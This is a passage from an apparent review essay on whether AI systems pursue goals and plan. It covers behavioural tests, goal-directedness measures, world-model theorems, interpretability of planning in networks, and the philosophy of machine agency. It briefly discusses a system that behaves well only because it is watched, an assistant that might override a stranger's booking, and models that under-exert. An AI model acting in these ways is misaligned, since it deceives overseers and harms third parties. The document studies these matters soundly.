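One early application of the method to machines used the video game CoinRun, in which a player crosses a level full of obstacles to collect a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues studied a reinforcement-learning agent, a system that learns by trial and error to get a reward, whose training levels always had the coin at the far right. When the coin was put directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Because guaranteeing the coin made no difference to what the agent did, Ward and colleagues conclude that getting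 the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for its policy, though they admit that they couldn't check every combination of outcomes. A second agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it, so it passed the test.

They also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, the model told the user to get emergency help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. They take this change as evidence that the model had intended to get the user medical help. In another test, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". The model stopped giving hints once the user said "banana", but continued when the user said "apple".

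In a further test, a user asked the model to translate a French text containing dangerous instructions, and it did. Oddly, when the user added that they already knew what the instructions said, the model refused. According to the behavioural definition, the model had intended to give the user that knowledge, since it no longer translated the text when the user was guaranteed to have the knowledge anyway.

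Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may not have connected the text with the danger until the user named it, in which case the test misattributes an intention. Or it may have made the connection all along, but the new sentence led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, it may have intended to provide the knowledge. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. A natural control would name the danger without saying that the user already has the knowledge. If the model refused then too, its refusal would not be evidence of what the translation was for. The "apple" prompt is a similar control in the word game, since it shows that GPT-4 didn't stop giving hints just because the user had named a fruit.

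### Does the system adapt, or does its maker?

The behavioural test assumes that an agent would adapt if its actions had different effects. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent this way in *Discovering Agents*. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change them if its customers reacted differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

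"Discovering Agents" uses as its main example a mouse that can walk left or right on ice. The mouse goes the way it chose with a probability of 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so right is the better choice. If the ice gets so slippery that the mouse goes the way it chose only a quarter of the time, choosing right gives it a 0.3 chance, so it should choose left. If it learns this and switches, it is adapting to the effects of its choices, and we have better evidence that it was after the cheese than if it had always gone right.

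Many systems don't adapt once they are built. If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But a designer who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most reinforcement-learning systems, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy no longer changes.

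A policy can therefore fit a goal because training selected it for achieving that goal, much as Nadia's choices fitted the timetable when only her brother was reading it. A frozen system can still adapt in a narrower sense. GPT-4's reply changed with the prompt while the network stayed the same, and Ward and colleagues rely on this when they call it an approximately robust agent. So whether the system or its training does the adapting depends on which changes we make and whether the system can detect them.

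### How well does an end predict behaviour?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict what it does. He called this the intentional stance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a measure of how well a utility function predicts a system's choices.

Few agents always choose the best action, so the measure allows for different levels of competence. For each level of expected utility an agent could achieve, it uses the most random policy that achieves that level. In a single decision, this means that better actions are more likely, and a number called the rationality parameter controls how much more likely. We choose the value that best predicts the system's behaviour and compare the result with random guessing:

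score = average log-probability of the system's choices under the best-fitting policy − average log-probability under random choice

Suppose a mouse can see which of two sides the cheese is on, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy predicts the mouse's choices with an average log-probability of −0.50. Random choice gives log(1/2), or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese or always avoided it would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, because the measure doesn't distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it.

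Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent was pursuing it than reaching a hard one. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for an agent that had to reach a goal region on a small grid while avoiding a cliff. When the region was one square long, the policy scored 37.8 on the utility function that rewarded reaching it. When the region was four squares long, the score fell to 18.9, because more policies would have done well by chance. However, the agent headed for the nearest part of the larger region, and a search for the utility function that best predicted its behaviour still found one with a score of about 35.

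The measure improves on the method of Kenton and colleagues in two ways. It allows for degrees, whereas theirs only sorts systems into agents and non-agents. Their method also requires the modeller to mark certain variables, such as how slippery the ice is, as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it can give different results for essentially the same model depending on whether the modeller does so.

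But predicting behaviour in familiar situations can't distinguish a goal from something that always accompanies it. In CoinRun's original levels, the coin was always at the end, so a utility function that rewards getting the coin could predict the first agent's behaviour very well. We need to move the coin to find out that the agent wasn't after it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest combining their measure with changes to the environment.

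The measure also has trouble distinguishing a means from an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence an outcome only through some intermediate variables, it will score at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. Suppose Nadia's choice of transport affects whether she gets the job only by affecting when she arrives. She will then score at least as high for arriving on time as for getting the job. To find out which she cares about for its own sake, we would have to break the connection between them, for example by telling her that the firm has filled the job.

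The measure is also uninformative if the utility function can range over the system's own actions. Every policy without randomness then gets the maximum score, much as Gallow can find desires that fit any choice. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little.

### Lack of effort or lack of ability?

A system that fails to achieve a goal may not be pursuing it, or it may be pursuing it badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a system uses:

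goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

The score is 1 if the system uses its abilities fully, even if it does the task badly, and 0 if it does no better than chance. For example, random choices might build a tower 15 cm high on average, while full use of a model's abilities would build one of 18 cm. If the model's towers average 16.5 cm, its score is 0.5.

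The experiments used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so it needed several to get a good estimate. In a separate test, Everitt and colleagues asked the model only to estimate the height of a block. They used its errors there to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully while building.

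They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out which arrangement to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on each of the four main tasks.

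In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them. This resembles Nadia's failure to intend the means to her end, though the model hadn't written that more measurements were *necessary*, and it may have had competing goals. Everitt and colleagues note that training may reward models for short answers or for finishing quickly. Their test measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so a model might score low because it is pursuing a different goal well.

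Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

The correction for ability depends on several assumptions. The model must understand how the smaller tasks fit together, or poor planning will look like lack of effort. It must also try at least as hard on the small tasks as on the large one, or the test will underestimate its ability. Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, and that longer conversations didn't explain the drop in performance. But the researchers had to exclude models trained to reason at length, because these often invented replies from the simulated world. The results therefore provide little evidence about the more capable systems released since.

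In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They asked it to reach a goal square on fully visible grids between 7 and 15 squares wide, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. It made more mistakes as the grids got larger and had more walls, but this could reflect a lack of ability as easily as a lack of goal-directedness. So they also changed the grids in ways that kept the difficulty the same, by rotating or reflecting them, or by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on its performance.

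This is evidence that the model was responding to the route and not to accidental features of the layout. A useless key on the grid could also attract the model, so the evidence doesn't show that only the goal influenced its choices. The test also doesn't change the value of reaching the goal square, as devaluation would.

### What behaviour leaves open

Even complete knowledge of how a system behaves in one environment may not tell us what it would do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments. We know that it aims for the best average results and has learned exactly how each treatment affects its present patients, but we don't know what causal model it has learned. We now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which improves their blood pressure.

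Two models could fit everything we have seen. They agree about the present patients but disagree about the new ones:

| | Treatment A succeeds | Treatment B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Present patients, both models | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

A system with the first model would choose B for the new patients, and a system with the second would choose A. They can differ because the present data don't show how a patient with poor blood pressure would have responded if a drug had improved it. The system's behaviour narrows its estimate of B's success rate minus A's for the new patients to between −0.4 and 0.8, whereas without any data it could lie anywhere between −1 and 1. But the narrower range still includes both positive and negative numbers, so we can't say which treatment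 the system would choose.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice in cases like this. The observer is more likely to be able to if the new condition was already common in the old environment. For instance, if most present patients already had good blood pressure, we would know more about how the treatments work for people who have it.

In this example we know the system's end and are unsure only about its beliefs. If we don't know its end either, even more explanations could fit its behaviour. We can often decide between them by running the new case as an experiment, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. But we can't do that if the new case is too dangerous to try or nobody has thought of it.

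Rajcic and Søgaard argue, in Arghal and colleagues' summary, that behavioural methods also falter when goals are coarse or underspecified, when there is uncertainty, and when several agents are involved. For example, the coarse goal of a better life could explain Nadia boarding the train, staying at home or taking the research ship, so none of these choices would test whether she has that goal.

Arghal and colleagues add that a system might behave well only because doing so serves some other goal. Suppose journalists want to know whether the Chancellor introduced her tax to help her husband's company. They could wait until he has sold it and see whether she abolishes the tax. Keeping the tax is some evidence that she cares about child obesity, unless she knows they are watching. Then she has a new reason to keep it, and the test no longer shows why she introduced it.

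## Do trained networks compute actions from ends?

Researchers can study a neural network more directly than journalists can study the Chancellor's reasoning, because they can inspect every number in the network and change any of them to see what happens. They can therefore investigate whether a network works out its actions from an end, as Nadia does when she plans her journey, or only repeats responses stored during training.

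Suppose a robot starts on the middle square of a row of five, and there is a reward on square 5. The reward is worth 1 if the robot gets it on its next move, and loses a tenth of its value with each further move. In model-free learning, the robot practises until it has a good estimate of how much reward follows each move:

| Square | Value of moving left | Value of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
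| 3 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The robot then makes whichever move has the higher number. The table doesn't record where a move leads. If we shift the reward to square 1, the robot keeps going right until enough unrewarded trips have changed the numbers. An overtrained rat makes the same kind of mistake when it keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

A model-based robot stores what each move does, for example that moving left from square 3 leads to square 2. When it learns that the reward is on square 1, it can calculate that going left is now worth 0.90 and going right 0.73, so it turns round without further practice.

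But a robot with stored responses can pass this test too. If it has practised with the reward at both ends, it can keep two tables and use whichever fits what it sees. Putting the reward on square 2 would reveal this, unless the robot has learned the rule "move towards the reward". That rule fails only when the robot must first move away from the reward to reach it. Each test rules out some stored responses and leaves others, so success can't by itself show that the robot computes its actions from its ends.

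A network can also learn the results of planning done during training. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a search program. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the network suggests moves to explore and estimates the outcome from each position the search reaches. The engine plays against itself, and training adjusts the network until its suggestions match how often the search visited each move. The network then gives almost immediately an answer that the search needed many predictions to find. It may only store the results of the search's planning, like the card on which Nadia's brother ranked her options, or it may have learned to do some planning itself. We have to look inside the network to find out.

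### What a capable agent must have learned

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that an agent could act intelligently without representing the world, because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can't be good at a wide enough range of goals unless its policy contains accurate information about what actions lead to. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Other researchers use the term for video generators and simulators, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous".

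The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- We can give the agent any goal from a large set. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every goal in the set, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

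It assumes nothing about how anyone built or trained the agent.

In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose we don't know that the mouse on ice goes the way it chooses with a probability of 0.75. We ask it to step right from the same spot 20 times, but first it must press one of two levers. The left lever wins if at most *r* of the steps go right, and the right lever wins if more than *r* do. When *r* is 14, the right lever is the better bet, with a 0.62 probability of winning. When *r* is 15, the left lever is better, with a probability of 0.59. If the mouse always makes the better bet, it switches levers between 14 and 15, and we can infer that the unknown probability is between about 0.72 and 0.77. With 200 steps, the range would be about a tenth as wide.

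A real agent won't always choose the better bet, so the theorem gives a limit on the error. If *P* is the true probability of a transition, then

error ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, if *P* is 0.75, the agent can handle goals with 200 subgoals, and it always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is less than 0.05. But for rare transitions, even a small error can be large compared with the probability, so an imperfect agent may have learned almost nothing about them.

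The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is optimal. To act well, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work now.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't fully observe their environment and to agents that are good at a smaller range of goals.

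Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove an earlier theorem about changes to the environment instead of changes of goal. They show that an agent must have learned a causal model if it does well under a large enough set of such changes. Bellot and colleagues' medical system illustrates the idea of the proof. It chose treatment B for its present patients, and two causal models fitted that choice but disagreed about patients on a second drug. Suppose the system must choose one treatment for a whole ward, knowing only what share of the patients take the second drug. On the first model, B is always better. On the second, B's success rate is 0.2 higher than A's among the present patients but 0.4 lower among those on the drug, so A is better once more than a third of the ward takes it. If the system does well on every ward, we can tell which model is right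 by checking whether it switches to A when the share passes a third.

Richens and Everitt mix changes in this way to recover the causal links and probabilities for all the variables that affect how well the agent does. This works in almost every environment that meets their assumptions. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may lack weak causal links.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent has to know which change has occurred and do well under every mixture of changes to individual variables. Its decision also must not affect the environment that its success depends on. A diagnosis can meet this last condition, but Nadia's journey can't, because each thing she does changes the situation she faces next. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to hold without this condition, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli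 and Mohan with an extension to sequences of decisions. The same paper points out that both theorems assume the agent receives an explicit label for its task or environment. An agent that has to infer its situation from experience must keep that information in its memory.

Neither theorem shows how an agent selects its actions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A mouse that had memorised which lever to press for each value of *r* would place the same bets as one that planned. We could calculate the slipperiness of the ice from the mouse's 21 memorised answers, even if it had never predicted where a step would take it. The proof needs only a small set of goals, so the list needn't be too long to memorise. If an agent did well at goals it had never met in training, that would be stronger evidence of planning,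 but a good rule of thumb might also explain it.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

To find out what a network does with its information, researchers often start by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts something, such as the agent's next move, from the network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can decode, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes as they expect.

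The clearest results come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

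Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board alone. When the predictions were drawn as arrows, they mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In some levels the network seemed to start with a short route, then replace it with a longer one because the short one was blocked. When the player had to stand still for five steps before acting, the decoded plans became more accurate.

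The evidence so far comes from decoding. To test whether these representations affect what the network does, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then changed the network's activations by adding patterns taken from the probes, so that it represented the short route as one it would never use and the long route as the one to take. They counted the intervention as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of about the same size.

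| Layer changed | Player's route, probe patterns | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the network in the right places. But the probe patterns did much better in almost every comparison, and the plans decoded afterwards often changed to match the new route.

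Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of the same design builds its plans. Its memory contains many grids of numbers, called channels, laid over the board. In some of these, the path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels. By editing the channels for box and player movements, they could make the network take a different action 88.1% of the time.

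The weights that connect these channels extend a plan one square at a time. If a plan pushes a box right from one square, the weights also raise the number for "right" on the next square. Other weights extend plans backwards from the targets, and others allow turns. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps so that another path can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the weights contain part of a model of what each action does. They got the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 level by making the weights that extend plans 1.4 times as strong.

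This is close to what Aristotle describes and what STRIPS does. The network works backwards from a target and forwards from the present position, and it abandons paths that prove impossible. When the targets are in different places, it builds a different plan. But training has fixed the kind of end it pursues, getting boxes onto targets. Nadia, by contrast, can use the same knowledge of trains to reach an interview or to avoid one.

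### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead in Leela's network, without the search program, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They chose 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and that are hard to judge without considering later moves. Sandmann and colleagues summarise three kinds of evidence:

- A probe could predict the player's next move but one from the network's activations. This is evidence from decoding alone.
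- The researchers replaced the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly different position. Changing the square to which the player would move on the next turn had an unusually large effect on the choice of the present move.
- Some parts of the network carry information from that future square back to the square involved in the present move. Blocking this connection also made the right move much less likely.

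The interventions show that information about a later move influences the present one. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers alternatives and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

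A network can also compute the right move in an intermediate layer and then output a different one. Sandmann and colleagues applied the network's final output step to its earlier layers to see which move each would produce. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output didn't. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed look-ahead working much as it does in puzzles the network solves.

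In 97% of these puzzles, the network's own estimates of who would win favoured the correct move over the one it chose. Most of the correct moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quieter move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that training had given it a general preference for safe moves. When they changed its activations to counter this preference, the network chose the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. So look-ahead is one influence on its choice, but a preference that is usually sensible can override it. Someone who tested only the network's moves would wrongly conclude that it couldn't solve these puzzles.

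### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it might still prepare for words that come later. Rhyming couplets are a convenient way to test this. If the first line ends in "fright", a model might choose "night" before it begins the second line, or it might look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of that line.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that one of the company's Haiku models selects a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Researchers have since looked for this kind of planning in open models. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes two stages. In forward planning, at the end of the first line, the model represents the rhyme for the second. In backward planning, it chooses the words of the second line so that they lead to that rhyme. Similarly, a model that is about to answer "elephant"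 has to write "an" first.

Only backward planning resembles means-end reasoning. A model that represents "night" before writing it has something like an end, but it reasons from that end only if the end affects which words it writes leading up to "night".

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tests both stages in the Qwen-3 family of models. The experimenters weakened the activations that represented the first line's rhyme and strengthened those for another rhyme. In the larger models tested (8 to 14 billion parameters), this changed the rhyme at the end of the second line, so the early representation has a causal effect on the ending. They then gave the altered second line, without its ending, to the unaltered model. It completed the line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the words before the ending can't have been strongly tied to the new rhyme. This doesn't rule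 out a weaker influence, because the first line was still in the input and favoured the original rhyme.

*What's the plan?* supports backward planning more strongly. It covers 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reports that changing their activations altered both stages. The two results are compatible if the models adjust some words in a line without building the whole line around its ending.

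A probe can sometimes decode a rhyme from an activation even if the model doesn't prepare the rhyme there. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls an activation "planning-compatible" if a probe can predict the rhyme from it much better than from activations elsewhere. Such an activation counts as causally active only if replacing it with one from a run with a different rhyme substantially redirects the model's output to that other rhyme, which may not happen.

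### A language model and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues also placed keys on some of the grids that GPT-OSS-20B had to cross, to test whether the model could handle a subgoal and whether something that only looked like one would distract it. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to fetch a key to open it. Another version had a key but no door. In a third, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it.

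| | Key needed for a door | Useless key, no door | Useless key on one of two equal routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% |
| Runs that picked up the key | 100% | 17% | 67.3% |
| Moves that were optimal | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% |

The agent always fetched the key when it needed to. But the prompt already included the instruction to go to the key first and then to the door if a door blocked the path. The model had to apply this instruction to a particular grid, but it didn't have to discover that the key was a means of getting past the door.

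When there was no door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. But only 2.8% of its moves were non-optimal, and random mistakes would also sometimes head towards the key, perhaps half the time when it lies diagonally across the grid. The results with two equally short routes are easier to interpret. An agent that ignored the key should take each route about equally often, but this one picked up the key in about two thirds of runs. Although taking the route with the key was not a mistake, it shows that something other than the distance to the goal influenced the choice. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always suppress this association.

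They then looked for a map of the grid inside the model. The model writes out reasoning before each move (which may or may not cause the move), so they trained probes on its activations just before and just after that reasoning. Before the reasoning, a probe with a hidden layer correctly identified what was on a square about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time on 11 × 11 grids. A linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time on those grids. Even on the largest grids, the hidden-layer probe's most likely positions for the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off, but it recovered walls poorly. After the reasoning, its overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

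The decoded maps might explain some of the model's mistakes. If Nadia walks to the wrong platform because she has misread the board, she is still trying to catch her train. Similarly, Arghal and colleagues found that on average 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. They take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But two of the four moves are often optimal on an open grid, so a slightly wrong map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, which suggests the model had information the probe missed.

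Another probe used the model's activations to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time with activations from before the reasoning, and 66.5% with those from after it. For longer sequences, the earlier activations worked better. The probe got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time with them, and less often with the later ones. Arghal and colleagues infer that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the longer route towards the next move. Random guessing would get five moves right only about 0.1% of the time, but this baseline is easy to beat because routes on a grid often repeat the same move several times.

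The causal evidence is much weaker than in Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that the right moves were different. They copied activations from one run into the other at a single layer, trying three layers and several places in the text. The model's move never changed in 456 attempts, possibly because the model could still use the original description of the grid in the other layers. Copying the activations at every layer together could change the move, but only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the answer. This comes close to giving the model a different grid or a different answer, respectively, so the result shows that the move depends on the grid, but not that the model uses the map that the probes decoded.

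The task was also easy in that the model could see the whole grid at every step. In early tests that hid parts of the grid until the agent came near, GPT-OSS-20B revisited places it had been and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model that OpenAI released in 2025, made the same mistakes. Both models reasoned mainly about their current position and very little about where they had been.

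## Do language models choose for good reasons?

When GPT-OSS-20B took the route with a useless key on it, the key probably affected its choice, but that doesn't mean the key was its reason. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, points out that we can explain what any machine does by its programming and surroundings. It is harder to say whether a machine can act on a consideration that it takes to favour the action.

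Suppose Nadia asks an assistant built on a language model to get her to the interview. It books the 8:15 train and writes that it chose this one because it arrives at 9:20. Someone might doubt that such a system acts on considerations at all. They might accept that it does, but doubt that it chose the train because of its arrival time. Or they might worry that it would have cancelled a stranger's booking just as readily to get her a seat.

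### Can a language model have motivating reasons?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some language agents already have beliefs and desires. In a language agent, a program keeps observations, goals and plans in files of ordinary English and gives them to a language model when the agent has to decide what to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't make the same claim about a language model by itself, which can't form memories or carry out long-term plans.

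Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory. The program records what the resident observes, and a language model picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the next day. One resident, whose backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans.

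Whether this resident wanted a party depends on what a desire is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the main theories:

| Theory | What a belief or desire requires | Do language agents qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositions to act | Being disposed to do what would satisfy one's desires if one's beliefs were true | Yes |
| Interpretation | Behaviour that makes sense as that of someone with the belief or desire | Yes |
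| Representation | An inner state with the right content that helps to cause what one does | Yes, because the sentences in the files do this |
| Dispositions that include conscious experience | Being disposed to have certain experiences as well as to act | Borderline at best, if they aren't conscious |
| Human-like organisation | A state with the role that psychologists find beliefs or desires playing in people | Perhaps not |

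The first theory is easy to satisfy. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on some versions of it, even a simple reinforcement-learning agent has beliefs. The climber who loses his grip also shows that having a belief and a desire is not enough for acting on a reason. The party planner gets from its goal to the invitations through a written plan, which looks less like an accident than the climber's slip. But this matters only if the plan's content affects what the agent does.

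In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that if we can explain a system well only by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals, that is evidence that it is one. He doesn't think the explanation makes it an agent. An engineer could describe Nadia's assistant as a long series of multiplications, and a neuroscientist could describe Nadia as a mass of firing neurons. Neither description rules out a more useful one in terms of what Nadia or the assistant is trying to do.

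List also requires that a system's beliefs and goals make a difference to its actions. A belief or goal makes the right kind of difference if the system wouldn't have acted as it did without it, and would act the same way in similar circumstances with it. We could test this by changing the time of the interview in the assistant's files from ten to three. If the assistant then books a later train, the entry made a difference. List sets out these requirements but doesn't try to settle whether any current system meets them.

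A language model may tell one user something and another user the opposite, so there may be no stable belief to mention in such explanations. Levinstein and Herrmann, whom List cites, reply that beliefs could help a model predict text, so whether it has them is largely an empirical question. But finding them is difficult. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had proposed for detecting what a model represents as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used in training. Apparently, the probes had learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence.

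Patrick Butlin sets a higher standard for desires than for agency. As Millière and Buckner explain, he counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select outputs that help it achieve a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably do this, especially after training on human feedback. To have desires, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have learned a coherent set of them. Most language agents don't meet this standard because they get their goals from their designers.

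It isn't obvious why the origin of a goal should matter here. A travel agent can book the 8:15 because it arrives at 9:20, even though getting to the interview is Nadia's goal, not his. Having an integrated set of goals seems more important. An assistant that cares only about getting Nadia to the interview has no other goal to weigh against that one, so it can see a stranger's booking only as an obstacle.

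Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities rather than a single threshold: representing the world, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from results and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards the light and looks for a place to settle has a little agency, and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room has some too. In their 2026 update, they say that people still set most of the end goals of AI agents, which are free mainly to choose sub-goals and carry out plans. That is a fair description of Nadia's assistant, which could still act on considerations about means without having chosen its end.

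### Why sampling might not be choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models act for reasons. His argument is about moral responsibility, which he thinks requires an agent to commit itself to what it does. To do that, the agent must be able to take its actions as its own, and its states must mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, so if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard can be mistaken, because her thought is about a dog whether or not anyone interprets it that way.

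Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling procedure draws one. The same prompt can produce different answers because the sampling is random, not because the model chooses among them.

Keshet is right about randomness, but the randomness doesn't show that the model isn't choosing. Users can make a model always output its most probable token, which removes the randomness and leaves the rest of the computation unchanged. If the model reasons at all, it must do so before the sampling. Similarly, if Nadia ruled out the taxi for good reasons and then tossed a coin to choose between the train and the bus, the coin toss wouldn't undo her reasoning about the taxi.

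Keshet's argument about what happens before the sampling is mainly that developers train a model to predict text, so it recognises patterns and doesn't grasp meanings. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a model can only predict tokens from the fact that it was trained to predict them, which they call the redescription fallacy. A training objective shapes what a system does but doesn't fully describe it, and developers usually train conversational models further, for example on human ratings of their answers. Leela's chess network also developed its look-ahead without anyone programming it in.

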